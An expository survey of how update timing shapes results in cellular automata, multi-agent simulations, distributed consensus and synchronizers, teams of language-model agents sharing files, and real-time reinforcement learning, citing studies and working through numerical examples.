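The update schedule affects other cellular automata besides Life. Fatès and Morvan also tested the 256 simplest one-dimensional automata. Some changed gradually as the synchrony rate fell, others changed abruptly as soon as it dropped below 1, and others had a threshold at a lower rate. A rule's behavior under synchronous updating did not show which of these would happen. In some automata, the schedule matters more than the starting state. Fatès describes pairs of runs that start in different states, use the same random sequence of updates, and soon become identical and stay so.

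### Who gets the square

Programs that simulate several agents usually present the agents' actions as simultaneous but often carry them out one after another. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) argue that this mismatch causes bugs. Their paper, *PettingZoo*, presents a library of simulated environments for training groups of agents by reinforcement learning.

In the usual model, called a partially observable stochastic game, all the agents observe, act and receive rewards together. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to step onto the same empty square, and the code handles Alice first because she is first in a list. Alice gets the square. Bob chose his action when the square was empty, but it is occupied by the time the code carries out his action. The simulator needs a tie-break, and here it uses the order of the list, although nobody chose that rule.

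Terry and colleagues found such a bug in an open-source version of *Cleanup*, a game in which agents clean a river so that apples will grow. An agent cleans by firing a beam up to five squares long, which stops at the first dirty square and cleans it. In their example, one agent's beam cleans a nearby square, and the other agent's beam then passes over it and cleans a square further away. If the two agents swap labels but keep their positions and actions, the beams fire in the opposite order and the far square stays dirty. The designers had the code break ties at random for movement but did not deal with ties between beams, and the bug went unnoticed for years.

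A tie-break can change which action is best. Suppose the contested square holds an apple worth 1, stepping costs 0.3, and Bob knows that Alice will step.

| Tie-break | Bob's expected gain from stepping |
|---|---|
| Alice goes first | −0.3 |
| Bob goes first | 0.7 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.2 |
| Neither gets the apple | −0.3 |

Bob should step if the second or third rule applies, and stay where he is otherwise. An agent trained in the simulator learns to exploit the tie-break along with the rest of the game, even if the designer didn't choose the tie-break deliberately.

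The order of events within a step also matters when agents are not competing for the same thing. In *Pursuit*, another game that Terry and colleagues examined, eight pursuers earn rewards by surrounding evaders that move at random. The code moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and only then checked for captures, so a surrounded evader could escape before the check. Swapping two lines of code removed this randomness from the reward. Agents trained on the corrected rewards earned 22% more on average with one learning method and 16% more with another.

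PettingZoo instead uses a model in which agents take turns. One agent observes the current state and acts, the state changes, and a function picks the next agent, possibly at random. The environment is also an agent, and chance events happen on its turns. Terry and colleagues prove that this model and the simultaneous one can represent the same games.

To represent a simultaneous game with N agents, the turn-taking model uses N + 1 turns. In the example, Alice's action goes into a queue, then Bob's does, and then the environment carries out both. As in Hutter's treatment of simultaneous moves, Alice's action stays hidden from Bob, so he can't react to it. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which players put their cards face down one by one and then reveal them together. To represent a turn-taking game, the simultaneous model includes a marker in its state for whose turn it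 is. Every agent submits an action at every step, but an action has an effect only if it is that agent's turn. If rewards are random, the state also records them.

Despite the proof, replacing one loop with the other can change a program's results. If Bob receives a fresh observation after Alice has moved, he avoids acting on stale information, the bug that Terry and colleagues want to prevent. But he is now playing a different game, in which he knows her move. Alice still gets every contested square if she always goes first. If the environment carries out queued actions together, its rule still has to specify who gets the square.

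*Causality and Consistency of State Update Schemes in Synchronous Agent-based Simulations*, by Tan, Andelfinger and colleagues, treats what agents read and what they write as separate problems. If a synchronous simulator updates agents one by one and overwrites their old values, later agents react to values that belong to the next timestep. Sometimes a careful order prevents this. On a straight single-lane road, where drivers respond only to the car in front, the simulator can start with the last car and work forwards, so that each driver reads the old position of the car ahead. A circular road has no last car, so the simulator has to keep the old and new values separately, or work out all the changes before applying any of them. The copying cells are the smallest such circle, and swapping two variables in a program usually requires a third for the same reason. Asynchronous cells can imitate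 synchronous ones in a similar way, by keeping their old values and waiting for their neighbours.

Keeping two sets of values doesn't help when two agents write to the same place. Tan and colleagues therefore add a function that picks one winner from all the agents competing for a resource. If the winner is whichever agent the computer processes first, a program that runs on several processors can give different results each time. If every agent has a unique priority number and the highest wins, the result is always the same, though with fixed numbers the same agents win every time. In a test with about two million agents moving on a grid, letting the first agent win was the fastest of five methods, but the only one that didn't guarantee repeatable results. Tan and colleagues looked at eight existing simulators in 2021. All eight had a way to stop agents from reading new values too early,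 but only three had a method for resolving conflicts.

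## What it costs to make separate parts act in shared steps

If the outcome depends on when each part updates, a designer can remove the dependence by making all the parts update together. This second defence of the state-update model changes the system so that the synchronous description is true of it, whereas the first left the system asynchronous and described it by its possible update orders. The parts can keep in step without a common clock by exchanging messages and waiting for one another.

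### Shared steps without a shared clock

Awerbuch's *Complexity of Network Synchronization* (1985) described a general method, which he called a synchronizer, for networks of processors in which every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes. A synchronizer lets a programmer write an algorithm as if all the processors acted on the ticks of one clock. It generates a series of pulses at each processor, and a processor may begin a new pulse only after it has received every message that its neighbours sent it in the previous pulse.

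The difficulty is that a processor doesn't know which messages to expect. If a neighbour is silent, it may have sent nothing, or its message may still be on the way. Awerbuch therefore has every recipient acknowledge every message. A processor is *safe* for a pulse once it has acknowledgements for everything it sent in that pulse, and a processor may start the next pulse once it knows that all its neighbours are safe. His three synchronizers differ in how this news travels:

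- **Alpha.** Each processor tells all its neighbours directly that it is safe.
- **Beta.** The processors first choose a leader and form a tree with the leader at the root. Each processor reports to the one above it when it and everything below it are safe. When the reports reach the leader, it sends a message back down the tree to start the next pulse.
- **Gamma.** The processors form clusters, with beta running inside each cluster and alpha running between neighbouring clusters.

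Alpha is fast but needs messages on every link. Beta needs messages only on the links of the tree, but they have to travel up the whole tree and back down. For example, give 1,024 processors the ten-digit binary numbers as labels, and link two processors if their labels differ in exactly one digit. Each processor then has ten neighbours, and there are 5,120 links. For gamma, let the four processors that share their first eight digits form a cluster. Apart from the acknowledgements, which all three methods need, one pulse costs:

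| Synchronizer | Messages per pulse | Longest chain of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 10,240 | 1 |
| Gamma | 5,120 | 9 |
| Beta | 2,046 | 20 |

Awerbuch proved that on some networks no synchronizer can do much better than this kind of trade-off between messages and time. Every pair of neighbours has to exchange some information between two pulses, since otherwise the next pulse could start while a message was still in transit. In a network with many links but no short cycles, a synchronizer that uses every link sends many messages. If it leaves a link unused, information has to travel a long route between the two ends of that link, which takes more time.

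*A Near-Optimal Deterministic Distributed Synchronizer* (2023) restates the bound for a two-round algorithm on n processors. An asynchronous version that runs in time proportional to k needs at least on the order of n^(1 + 1/k) messages. The bound applies to synchronizers that generate every pulse at every processor, so one that uses fewer messages in the same time has to let some processors skip pulses, which gives up part of the shared numbering. Such synchronizers exist. *Synchronization in Anonymous Networks Under Arbitrary Dynamics* (2025) credits Ghaffari and Trygub with the first deterministic synchronizer that is near-optimal in both time and number of messages, though it requires a fixed network in which every processor has its own identity.

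Processors can also be on different pulses at the same moment. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), all three of Awerbuch's synchronizers keep neighbours in step, but only beta keeps the whole network in step. Under alpha, a processor can be one pulse ahead of its neighbour, and so up to ten pulses ahead of the processor at the opposite corner of the example network. A processor that receives a message from a neighbour's next pulse has to hold the message until it reaches that pulse.

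The processors' states at the end of pulse 7 may therefore never all exist at the same moment. They still form a consistent cut if we count the held messages as in transit, and a single update function maps this cut to the cut for pulse 8. So the state-update model describes a synchronized network exactly, as long as each timestep refers to a cut rather than a moment in time.

### Waiting for the slowest part

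A shared step lasts as long as its slowest part takes. Suppose ten parts each take a random time with a mean of 1 for their share of a step, and that the times are exponentially distributed, which means that a part is always equally likely to finish in the next instant, however long it has been working. While all ten are working, the first one finishes after 1/10 of a unit on average. Nine are then left, and the next finishes after another 1/9. The average length of the whole step is therefore

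1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.93.

Each part works for about a third of the time and waits for the other two-thirds. The step takes 5.19 units with a hundred parts and 7.49 with a thousand.

Parts lose time waiting because their step times vary. If every part always took 1 unit, none would wait. If the times were spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, ten parts would need 1.82 units per step on average.

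These figures are for a barrier, a point that every part has to reach before any part may go on. Beta imposes a barrier at every pulse. Under alpha, a part waits only for its neighbours, so a delay takes d pulses to affect a part d links away, and it has no effect there if that part is already waiting for something slower. But if one part is always slow, the whole network eventually slows to its pace under either method.

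### When a part may have crashed

If one part stops altogether, so does everything else. Under alpha, the neighbours of a crashed processor wait for a report that never comes, and soon their own neighbours wait too. Under beta, the leader never receives confirmation that the whole tree is safe. The other parts cannot reliably solve this by carrying on without any part that fails to answer, because if nothing limits delays, they cannot tell a crashed part from a slow one.

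Also in 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no design can remove this difficulty. They studied the consensus problem, in which each process starts with a 0 or a 1 and the processes must agree on one of the two values. Both outcomes must be possible, which excludes the trivial protocol that always chooses 0. Databases face this problem when several machines must either all keep a change or all discard it.

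Some of the assumptions make agreement easier. Every message arrives exactly once and undamaged, a process can send to all the others in a single step, and at most one process may crash. But processes have no clocks, and messages and processes can be arbitrarily slow. The theorem is that every deterministic protocol that meets the two conditions on decisions has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

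The proof follows the system's global state, or configuration. A configuration is *bivalent* if both decisions can still follow from it.

**Some starting configuration is bivalent, meaning that its inputs don't settle the decision.** Suppose three processes decide 0 if their inputs are 000 and 1 if their inputs are 111. The inputs can be changed one at a time, from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111. If the inputs always settled the decision, it would have to switch from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring configurations, which differ in only one process's input. But if that process crashes before it does anything, the other two have the same information in both cases and must decide the same way, which contradicts the switch.

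**Any waiting message can arrive without settling the decision.** Take a bivalent configuration in which a message m is waiting for process p, and suppose, for contradiction, that m's arrival always settles the decision, whatever other events happen first. It would settle the decision as 0 at some points and as 1 at others, so there would be two points, separated by a single event e, at which m's arrival had different results. Say that delivering m at the first point leads to 0, while delivering it after e leads to 1.

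- If e happens at a process other than p, the two events don't affect each other. The order "m, e" then gives the same configuration as "e, m", although one leads to 0 and the other to 1.
- If e happens at p, let p pause before either event. Since p might have crashed, the others have to reach a decision without it. When p wakes up, it can take m at once, which leads to 0, or e and then m, which leads to 1. But the others have already decided.

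Both cases are contradictions, so m can arrive at some point and leave the configuration bivalent.

A scheduler can keep the decision open forever. It starts from a bivalent configuration, meaning one from which either decision can still be reached, and serves the processes in turn. Before delivering each process's oldest message, it runs whatever other events are needed for the configuration to remain bivalent after the delivery. Every process keeps working and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

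No process crashes in that run. The possibility of a crash is enough, because the protocol must be able to decide without any given process. If crashes were impossible, every process could wait for all the inputs and apply a fixed rule. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if some processes are dead from the start, as long as a majority is alive and none dies later.

The proof shows a limit on the ability of an asynchronous system's parts to bring about an agreed result. It gives no reason to doubt that such a system can be described by its global states and a single sequence of events, because the proof itself describes the system that way, as Lamport's state machines do.

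### What synchrony buys

With shared steps and reliable messages, processes can detect a crash when another process sends nothing in a round when it should have. This makes consensus possible in f + 1 rounds if at most f processes crash. In every round, each process sends all the others the set of inputs it has so far. After the last round, it decides on the smallest value in its set.

Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, and process 1 crashes during the first round, after sending its value to process 2 but not process 3. Process 2 has both values and process 3 has only the 1, so they would disagree if they decided immediately. In the second round process 2 passes on the 0, and both decide 0. In general, if f processes crash over f + 1 rounds, at least one round has no crash. All the survivors end that round with the same set of values, and later rounds don't change it. *Loosely-self-stabilizing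 Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems* (2021) cites a proof that no deterministic method can always reach agreement in fewer rounds.

No synchronizer can tolerate even one crash on an asynchronous network. If one could, the processes could run the two-round algorithm on top of it and reach the consensus that Fischer and colleagues proved impossible.

*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026), however, calls the result "brittle" because slight changes to the model's assumptions make consensus possible again. One such change is to assume *partial synchrony*, in which message delays have a limit that nobody knows in advance. A process can then use a timeout to detect crashes, and lengthen the timeout each time a process it suspected turns out to be alive. Eventually the timeout exceeds the limit and the false suspicions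 stop.

Until then, a protocol has to stay safe when it guesses wrongly about which processes have crashed. It can do this by requiring a majority for each decision. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two groups can't decide separately when each treats the other as crashed. Requiring a majority reduces the number of crashes the protocol can tolerate. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists the limits for N processes as N − 1 crashes under synchrony and (N − 1)/2 under partial synchrony. A system of five processes can therefore tolerate up to four crashes under synchrony and two under partial synchrony.

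Another option is to add a failure detector, a service that reports which processes seem to have crashed, though its reports may be wrong for a while. *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (Lynch and Sastry, 2015) adapts arguments from the impossibility proof to show how such a service helps, and gives a new proof that a detector called Ω provides the least information enough to reach consensus. Ω eventually gives every surviving process the name of the same surviving process, which can then act as leader.

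The third escape is randomness. Processes that can't settle on a value toss coins and try again. If five processes toss independently, they all get the same result with probability 1/16, and an adversary who controls the delays can't predict the tosses. The chance that they never match in k attempts is (15/16)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. A run that never reaches a decision remains possible but has probability 0.

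All three workarounds weaken what a shared step means. With timeouts, the parts act as if they were synchronous, though sometimes they aren't. When the parts use random coin flips instead, nobody can say in advance how many steps they will take to agree.

### Agents that work in rounds

Researchers have recently begun to measure the overhead of coordination in teams of language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action, such as reading or changing a file, and adds the result to the model's next input. In a team, several agents work on the same files at once.

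Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Some tasks depended on others. In the most parallel set, eighteen of the twenty tasks were independent, and in the most serial set, sixteen formed a chain. The researchers either assigned the tasks in advance or let the agents choose their own.

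A rule called Amdahl's law limits the possible gain. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. For five agents this is 3.6 for the most parallel tasks (p = 0.9) and 1.2 for the most serial ones (p = 0.2). The measured results were lower:

| Median | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
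| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Straggler gap | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A team that chose its own tasks was typically slower than a single agent. The comparison probably makes these teams look faster than they were, because the researchers repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that kept failing. Runs hit the limit 91 times, all in teams that chose their own tasks.

The straggler gap is the difference between the slowest agent's time and the average time in a round, so it measures waiting at a barrier. The experiment ran in shared steps. In each round, a control program gave every agent the current task list, sent all the requests to the model at once, waited for the answers, and carried out the resulting actions one after another. A lock prevented two agents from editing the same file at the same time.

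The experiment therefore compares two ways of dividing up work within a synchronous loop, rather than synchronous teams with asynchronous ones. It also shows that shared steps can themselves cause conflicts. In the first round of one run, three agents claimed the same task, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Each had seen a list that showed the task as unclaimed. If they had acted in turn, each with a fresh list, the second agent would have seen the first one's claim.

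### Writing from an old reading

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models agents without rounds. Each operation has three phases: an agent reads some shared values, the language model generates a response, and the agent writes the result. Generation can take seconds to minutes, and other agents may write in the meantime. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads the date 14 June from a shared record. While the model drafts the booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the flight agent still books the flight for 14 June.

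Khan calls this *stale generation*. It occurs when agent i reads a value, a different agent j later writes a different value to the same place, and agent i makes its own write only after that:

read by i < write by j < write by i.

In Wentworth's cache example, two of the six orders involve stale generation, but only one leaves the cache wrong. Stale generation therefore describes what a write is based on, and it may or may not do harm.

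Khan measured how often it happened in 300 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each of three workloads:

| Workload | What the agents do | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | One agent writes a plan, then another carries it out | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter, a triager and an engineer pass a ticket along | 35% |
| Edit-review | Two agents read the same document, then both write | 100% |

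Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce extreme rates. In plan-execute, the agents work one after the other, so there is almost no opportunity for a stale read. In edit-review, both agents read the document before either writes, so one of them always writes from an old reading. He uses the workloads to test whether his detector can tell such cases apart, and he warns against treating the rates as estimates for real systems.

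His other tests show how much the rate of stale generation depends on shared values that can change. He found none in 600 existing records of agent teams, but most of those teams pass messages or otherwise avoid the pattern. He also tested six scenarios modelled on published templates. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the scenario with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five.

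Khan tested whether stale values affected agents' decisions by rerunning the decisions with fresh values. The decision changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer whose job was to assess the document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer that could also consult the original ticket, and in none of 100 for an editor that wrote a text without relying on what it had read.

### Locks, retries and notices

Database designers have long used two methods to prevent such errors. With *locking*, a transaction reserves the values it uses, and others have to wait. With *snapshot isolation*, in the stricter form that Khan recommends, transactions run without waiting, and at the end of each one the system rejects the result if another has changed the values it read.

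Khan compared the costs of locking and snapshot isolation with those of an unprotected system. On the triage workload, locking raised the cost per session by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made little difference on the other two workloads. Snapshot isolation cost less than locking. A comparison of matched sessions found that it used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the unprotected system on plan-execute, while coarser comparisons found no clear difference.

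These figures count tokens and money, not finished work. In edit-review, both methods rejected the reviewer's contribution in every session, so the cost was low partly because the agents never delivered that work. In a further test with GPT-4o mini, rejected agents tried again. Each rejection added roughly one repeated generation, so the extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of attempts that failed.

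The loss is greater when a conflict discards a whole task. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that manage live computer systems, describes a failure recorded on a real cluster of servers. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair these services, and agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the version number before A corrected it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy had the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the good version.

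The two agents never changed the same object. Giving each agent its own files to write, a common precaution, would therefore not have helped.

Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that conflict in ways like this and ran each pair ten times under each of five methods, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Average speed relative to one agent at a time | Time for the trial-copy case | Result in that case |
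|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | right |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | wrong |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | right |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 | 63.7 s | right |
| Notices (CoAgent) | 1.4 | 32.8 s | right |

Without coordination, only 13% of the trials ended correctly. Locks removed nearly all the gain from working in parallel, because agents read widely before they act. Each agent soon held a lock on something the other needed to change, and the pair deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. Aborting and retrying discarded a task an average of 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time. The pairs were chosen because they conflict, so these figures describe heavy contention, not typical work.

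When a write changes something that another agent has read, CoAgent, the paper's own system, notifies that agent instead of blocking or restarting it. The agent then judges whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected actions. In the trial-copy case, agent B learned that the version had changed and corrected one field. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time. Its correctness was about 5% lower, because in five of a hundred trials the agent misjudged whether a notice mattered.

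Agents that rely on notices alone can keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. The first sets x to 4, so the second sets y to 2, which makes the first change x to 1, and so on. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notices only from lower ranks to higher ones. If the first agent ranks lower, the second adjusts to it but not the reverse, and the values stay at x = 4 and y = 2. If writes land in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them by rank. An irreversible action, such as a payment, has to wait until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

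The result is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in order of rank. CoAgent thus restores a single timeline of whole tasks, but the agents don't act in shared steps within those tasks. Like Lamport's tie-breaks, the ranking is a convention that the tasks don't determine.

### What stays in the agent's context

An agent keeps what it has read in its context, the text that the model receives with each request. If the source later changes, the old text remains. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls an observation stale if it is still in the context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the same source again.

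They tested this with forty questions that an agent could answer from a folder of documents. Before each run, they altered a relevant fact in the folder. As soon as the agent had read the altered fact, a control program restored the original, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the restored text. They compared four ways of handling the change:

- **Nothing:** the agent gets no sign of the change.
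- **Alert:** a line of text tells the agent which file has changed.
- **Diff:** the agent has to look at the old and new wording before it may answer.
- **Concord:** their own system corrects the old text in the context, or removes it and requires the agent to read the file again.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
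| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Diff | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the documents did not change, so the errors came from the stale text. An alert helped mainly when the agent acted on it. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread a file after an alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 6 of 22 for those that did not. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the diff method across the three models combined.

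The perfect score comes from a narrow test in which each altered fact changed back once and the system could observe every change. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool. It corrects the observation but not the summaries or plans the agent has already drawn from it. Because it repairs the context between requests, a file that changes while the model is generating an answer can still produce a stale generation in Khan's sense.

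## Timesteps when the environment does not wait

A single agent can also act on stale information if its surroundings change while it is deciding what to do. This cannot happen in the standard loop, where the environment stays the same from each observation until the next action. That is accurate for chess but not for driving, because other cars keep moving while the driver decides.

### A waiting loop and a live loop

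Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write out both cases as short programs. The agent is a language model that produces some reasoning and then an action. One pass through each program goes like this:

| | Environment waits | Environment runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Give the model its context | Give the model its context |
| Wait | Until the model has produced an action | For a fixed interval |
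| Action | The model's action | The model's action if it is ready, otherwise a null action |
| Next state | Compute it from the present state and the action | Compute it from the present state and the action |
| Record | Add the reasoning, the action and the new state | Add the reasoning so far, the action or null, and the new state |

The important difference is in the second line, where the left program starts the next timestep when the model finishes and the right program starts it at a time set by the environment's clock. If the interval between timesteps is long enough for the model to finish every answer, the two programs do the same thing.

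Schneider and colleagues call the left-hand loop synchronous, but that word has a different meaning for cellular automata. "Waiting loop" and "live loop" are clearer names.

In the game *Frogger*, a frog has to cross a road. Suppose a car will reach the frog's square at the third update, and the model needs 250 tokens of reasoning to decide to move. If the environment updates every 400 tokens, the frog moves at the first update. If it updates every 50 tokens, the model has produced only 150 tokens when the car arrives and hits the frog.

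A null action still has consequences, so the modeller has to specify them. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses games in which a snake keeps moving in the same direction when its controller is late, while a cook stands still.

The live loop is still a state-update model. Its state consists of the environment's state and the agent's context, including any unfinished reasoning, and one rule updates both at each tick. But the environment may have left the state that prompted the agent's action by the time the action takes effect.

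### Adding the pending action to the state

One fix is to give the agent exactly one timestep to choose each action, so it works out the next action while the environment carries out the current one. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) showed that this setup is an ordinary Markov decision process if the state also includes the action about to take effect.

A robot is at position 3 on a line. If its pending action is "left", it will be at 2 after the next step, and if the action is "right", it will be at 4. Determining its next position therefore requires both its current position and its pending action, as in the pair (3, left).

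In the enlarged process, the agent in state (s, a) picks a new action. The environment applies the pending action a to s, moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and gives the reward r(s, a). The new action then becomes the pending action.

To prove that this matches the live interaction, compare the probabilities of moving from (s, a) to (s′, a′). In the live version the environment and the agent work side by side during the step, so the probability is

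p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s, a),

where π is the agent's policy. In the enlarged process the agent and environment take turns as usual, and we have to add up the cases for every action b that the agent might pick:

Σ_b π(b | s, a) p(s′ | s, a) [b = a′].

The bracket equals 1 if b is a′ and 0 otherwise, so the only remaining term is the same product. The reward doesn't depend on b, so averaging over b leaves it unchanged. The Bellman equation therefore applies again, with pairs (s, a) in place of states.

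All three assumptions can still hold. The agent and the environment now change at the same time, each based on the other's previous value, like the thermostat that always responded one step late. This is closer to a synchronous update than turn-taking is.

Ramstedt and Pal point out that their process is equivalent to one with a constant delay of one step. They also prove a converse, that adding a marker for whose turn it is converts a board game into a live process in which the board changes only at every other step.

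The repair makes learning harder. A newly chosen action affects neither the immediate reward nor the next state of the world, so a learner that doesn't account for this delay needs two updates instead of one to discover the action's effect. In the 2019 experiments, a standard algorithm did worse on live versions of simulated robot tasks than on the waiting versions. An algorithm that used the known delay learned much faster on the live versions.

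Longer delays make the state larger. If choosing takes ten steps and there are five actions, each state of the world comes with 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible queues of pending actions. Designers of robot controllers still use this idea. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) concerns robots that continue with earlier actions while a large model computes new ones. An old observation and the actions committed since then give a good but imperfect estimate of where the robot will be.

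The one-step rule also needs a fixed computing time. *SmoothRL* (2026), a training method for such robots, estimates an upper limit on the time the model needs and always waits that long before switching to the new actions. If the limit is 100 milliseconds and the model finishes in 60, the system idles for 40 milliseconds that it could have used to work from a fresher observation. A single agent therefore loses time to keep its steps regular, as a team does when it waits at a barrier.

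### Steps of variable length

Another option is to let steps differ in length. In a semi-Markov decision process, each choice leads to a next state and also to a duration τ, which may be random. The Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, τ, r | s, a) (r + γ^τ v(s′)),

where the inner sum runs over s′, τ and r, and r is the discounted reward collected along the way. With γ = 0.9 per second, the value of the next state counts for 81% if the agent gets there after two seconds and 35% if it takes ten. The discount now follows elapsed time, so steps taken by unrelated processes no longer shrink a reward, as they did in an interleaving.

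Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, object that semi-Markov processes don't capture how the environment changes while the agent is computing. These models account for the time an action takes to run, but assume that choosing the action takes no time.

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) accounts for an environment that does not wait by adding a default behaviour for moments when the agent has no action ready, and a delay between the observation and the action based on it. In a game that runs at 60 frames per second, a model that needs 100 milliseconds takes six frames to choose an action. The game follows the default behaviour for five frames, then applies the chosen action to a later screen than the one the model used to choose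 it.

Semi-Markov processes let the time between an agent's decisions vary, but the decisions still come in one numbered sequence, which does not need equal spacing. In the version by Riemer and colleagues, that sequence is built on a regular sequence of frames.

The step length can also depend on events in the environment. According to *React When You Need To* (2026), most robot systems that compute while moving call their model continuously or at a preset rate. The paper's method instead starts a computation when an event requires one.

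### Acting before learning

Part of the delay comes from the order in which a program does its work. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, repeats four operations: take an action, observe the result, choose the next action, and learn from what happened. It chooses the next action before it starts learning but doesn't take that action until learning ends. Travnik and colleagues reordered these operations in Reactive SARSA, which takes each action as soon as it has chosen it and learns afterwards.

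When the environment waits for the agent, the swap doesn't change the history, because both versions choose the next action before they learn, and both learn from the same experiences in the same order. A model that contains only states, actions and rewards therefore can't represent the difference between them.

In a live environment, Reactive SARSA responds faster than ordinary SARSA. Suppose an emergency begins at a random moment during a 50-millisecond learning update, and everything else is instantaneous. Reactive SARSA finishes the update after 25 milliseconds on average, observes the emergency and stops. Ordinary SARSA finishes the update in the same time, but then takes the action it had already chosen, observes the emergency, chooses to stop, and completes another full update before stopping, which takes 75 milliseconds on average.

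Travnik and colleagues tested this on a robot arm moving towards an egg. Four people pressed a button to signal the learning agent to stop the arm. Over 80 attempts with each method, ordinary SARSA failed to stop in time more than four times as often as Reactive SARSA, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

The swap removes only the wait for learning. The agent still needs time to choose an action, and with a large model, choosing takes longer than learning.

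### Several choices in progress at once

Riemer and colleagues keep the slow model and run several copies of it. They analyse this approach using regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy that acts at every step of the environment. They prove that regret in a live environment is the sum of three parts.

The agent loses some reward while it learns what works. This loss also occurs when the environment waits for the agent, and the loss per second can shrink towards zero over time.

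**Inaction.** At some steps the agent has no action ready. If the environment steps every τ_M seconds and the agent acts every τ_I seconds, then over a time τ the number of steps without an action is

(τ / τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M) / τ_M.

If a game runs at 60 frames per second and an agent acts every 100 milliseconds, the default behaviour applies in 3,000 of the 3,600 frames in a minute. If that behaviour is always wrong, the loss grows in proportion to the number of these frames, and learning cannot remove it.

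Delay can make an action out of date by the time it takes effect. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. The worst-case loss per action depends on 1 − p^d, where d is the number of timesteps the agent takes to choose. With p = 0.99, 1 − p^d is about 6% for six timesteps and 45% for sixty. It is zero in a fully predictable environment.

Running several copies of the model at once can remove the inaction. If a choice takes six frames, six copies that start one frame apart deliver one action per frame. The starts have to be staggered because copies that start together also finish together and overwrite each other's actions. A slower model needs proportionally more copies, so at 60 frames per second, a model that takes a second to choose needs sixty.

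Each action is still based on an observation six frames old. Adding the pending actions to the state isn't possible here either, because when one copy starts, the other five are still computing theirs.

The experiments, which used networks of up to a billion parameters, fit this analysis. In *Tetris*, where pieces keep falling, a single copy of a network with a million parameters or more did no better than random play, while staggered copies did much better. In the Atari game *Krull*, which is fairly predictable, staggered agents beat human scores despite a considerable delay. In *Boxing*, against an erratic opponent, they fell below human level as the delay grew.

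Staggering breaks the assumption that all parts update together, because the copies start and finish at different times. The game itself still has a definite state at every frame and a single frame count.

### Why shorter steps can make learning harder

Shorter timesteps let an agent react sooner, but they can also interfere with learning. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proved that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, stops working as timesteps get shorter.

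Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s for one step and then follows its policy. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a robot is 5 metres from a charger and moves at 1 metre per second, either towards it or away from it. It gets a reward of 10 on arrival, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per second, so heading straight there is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.905. If the robot spends its first step of δ seconds moving away and then heads straight there, it arrives 2δ seconds later, and the reward is worth 10 × 0.9^(5 + 2δ).

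| Step length δ | Q (towards) | Q (away) | Difference | Difference ÷ δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5.905 | 4.783 | 1.122 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 s | 5.905 | 5.782 | 0.123 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 s | 5.905 | 5.892 | 0.012 | 1.24 |
| 0.001 s | 5.905 | 5.904 | 0.001 | 1.24 |

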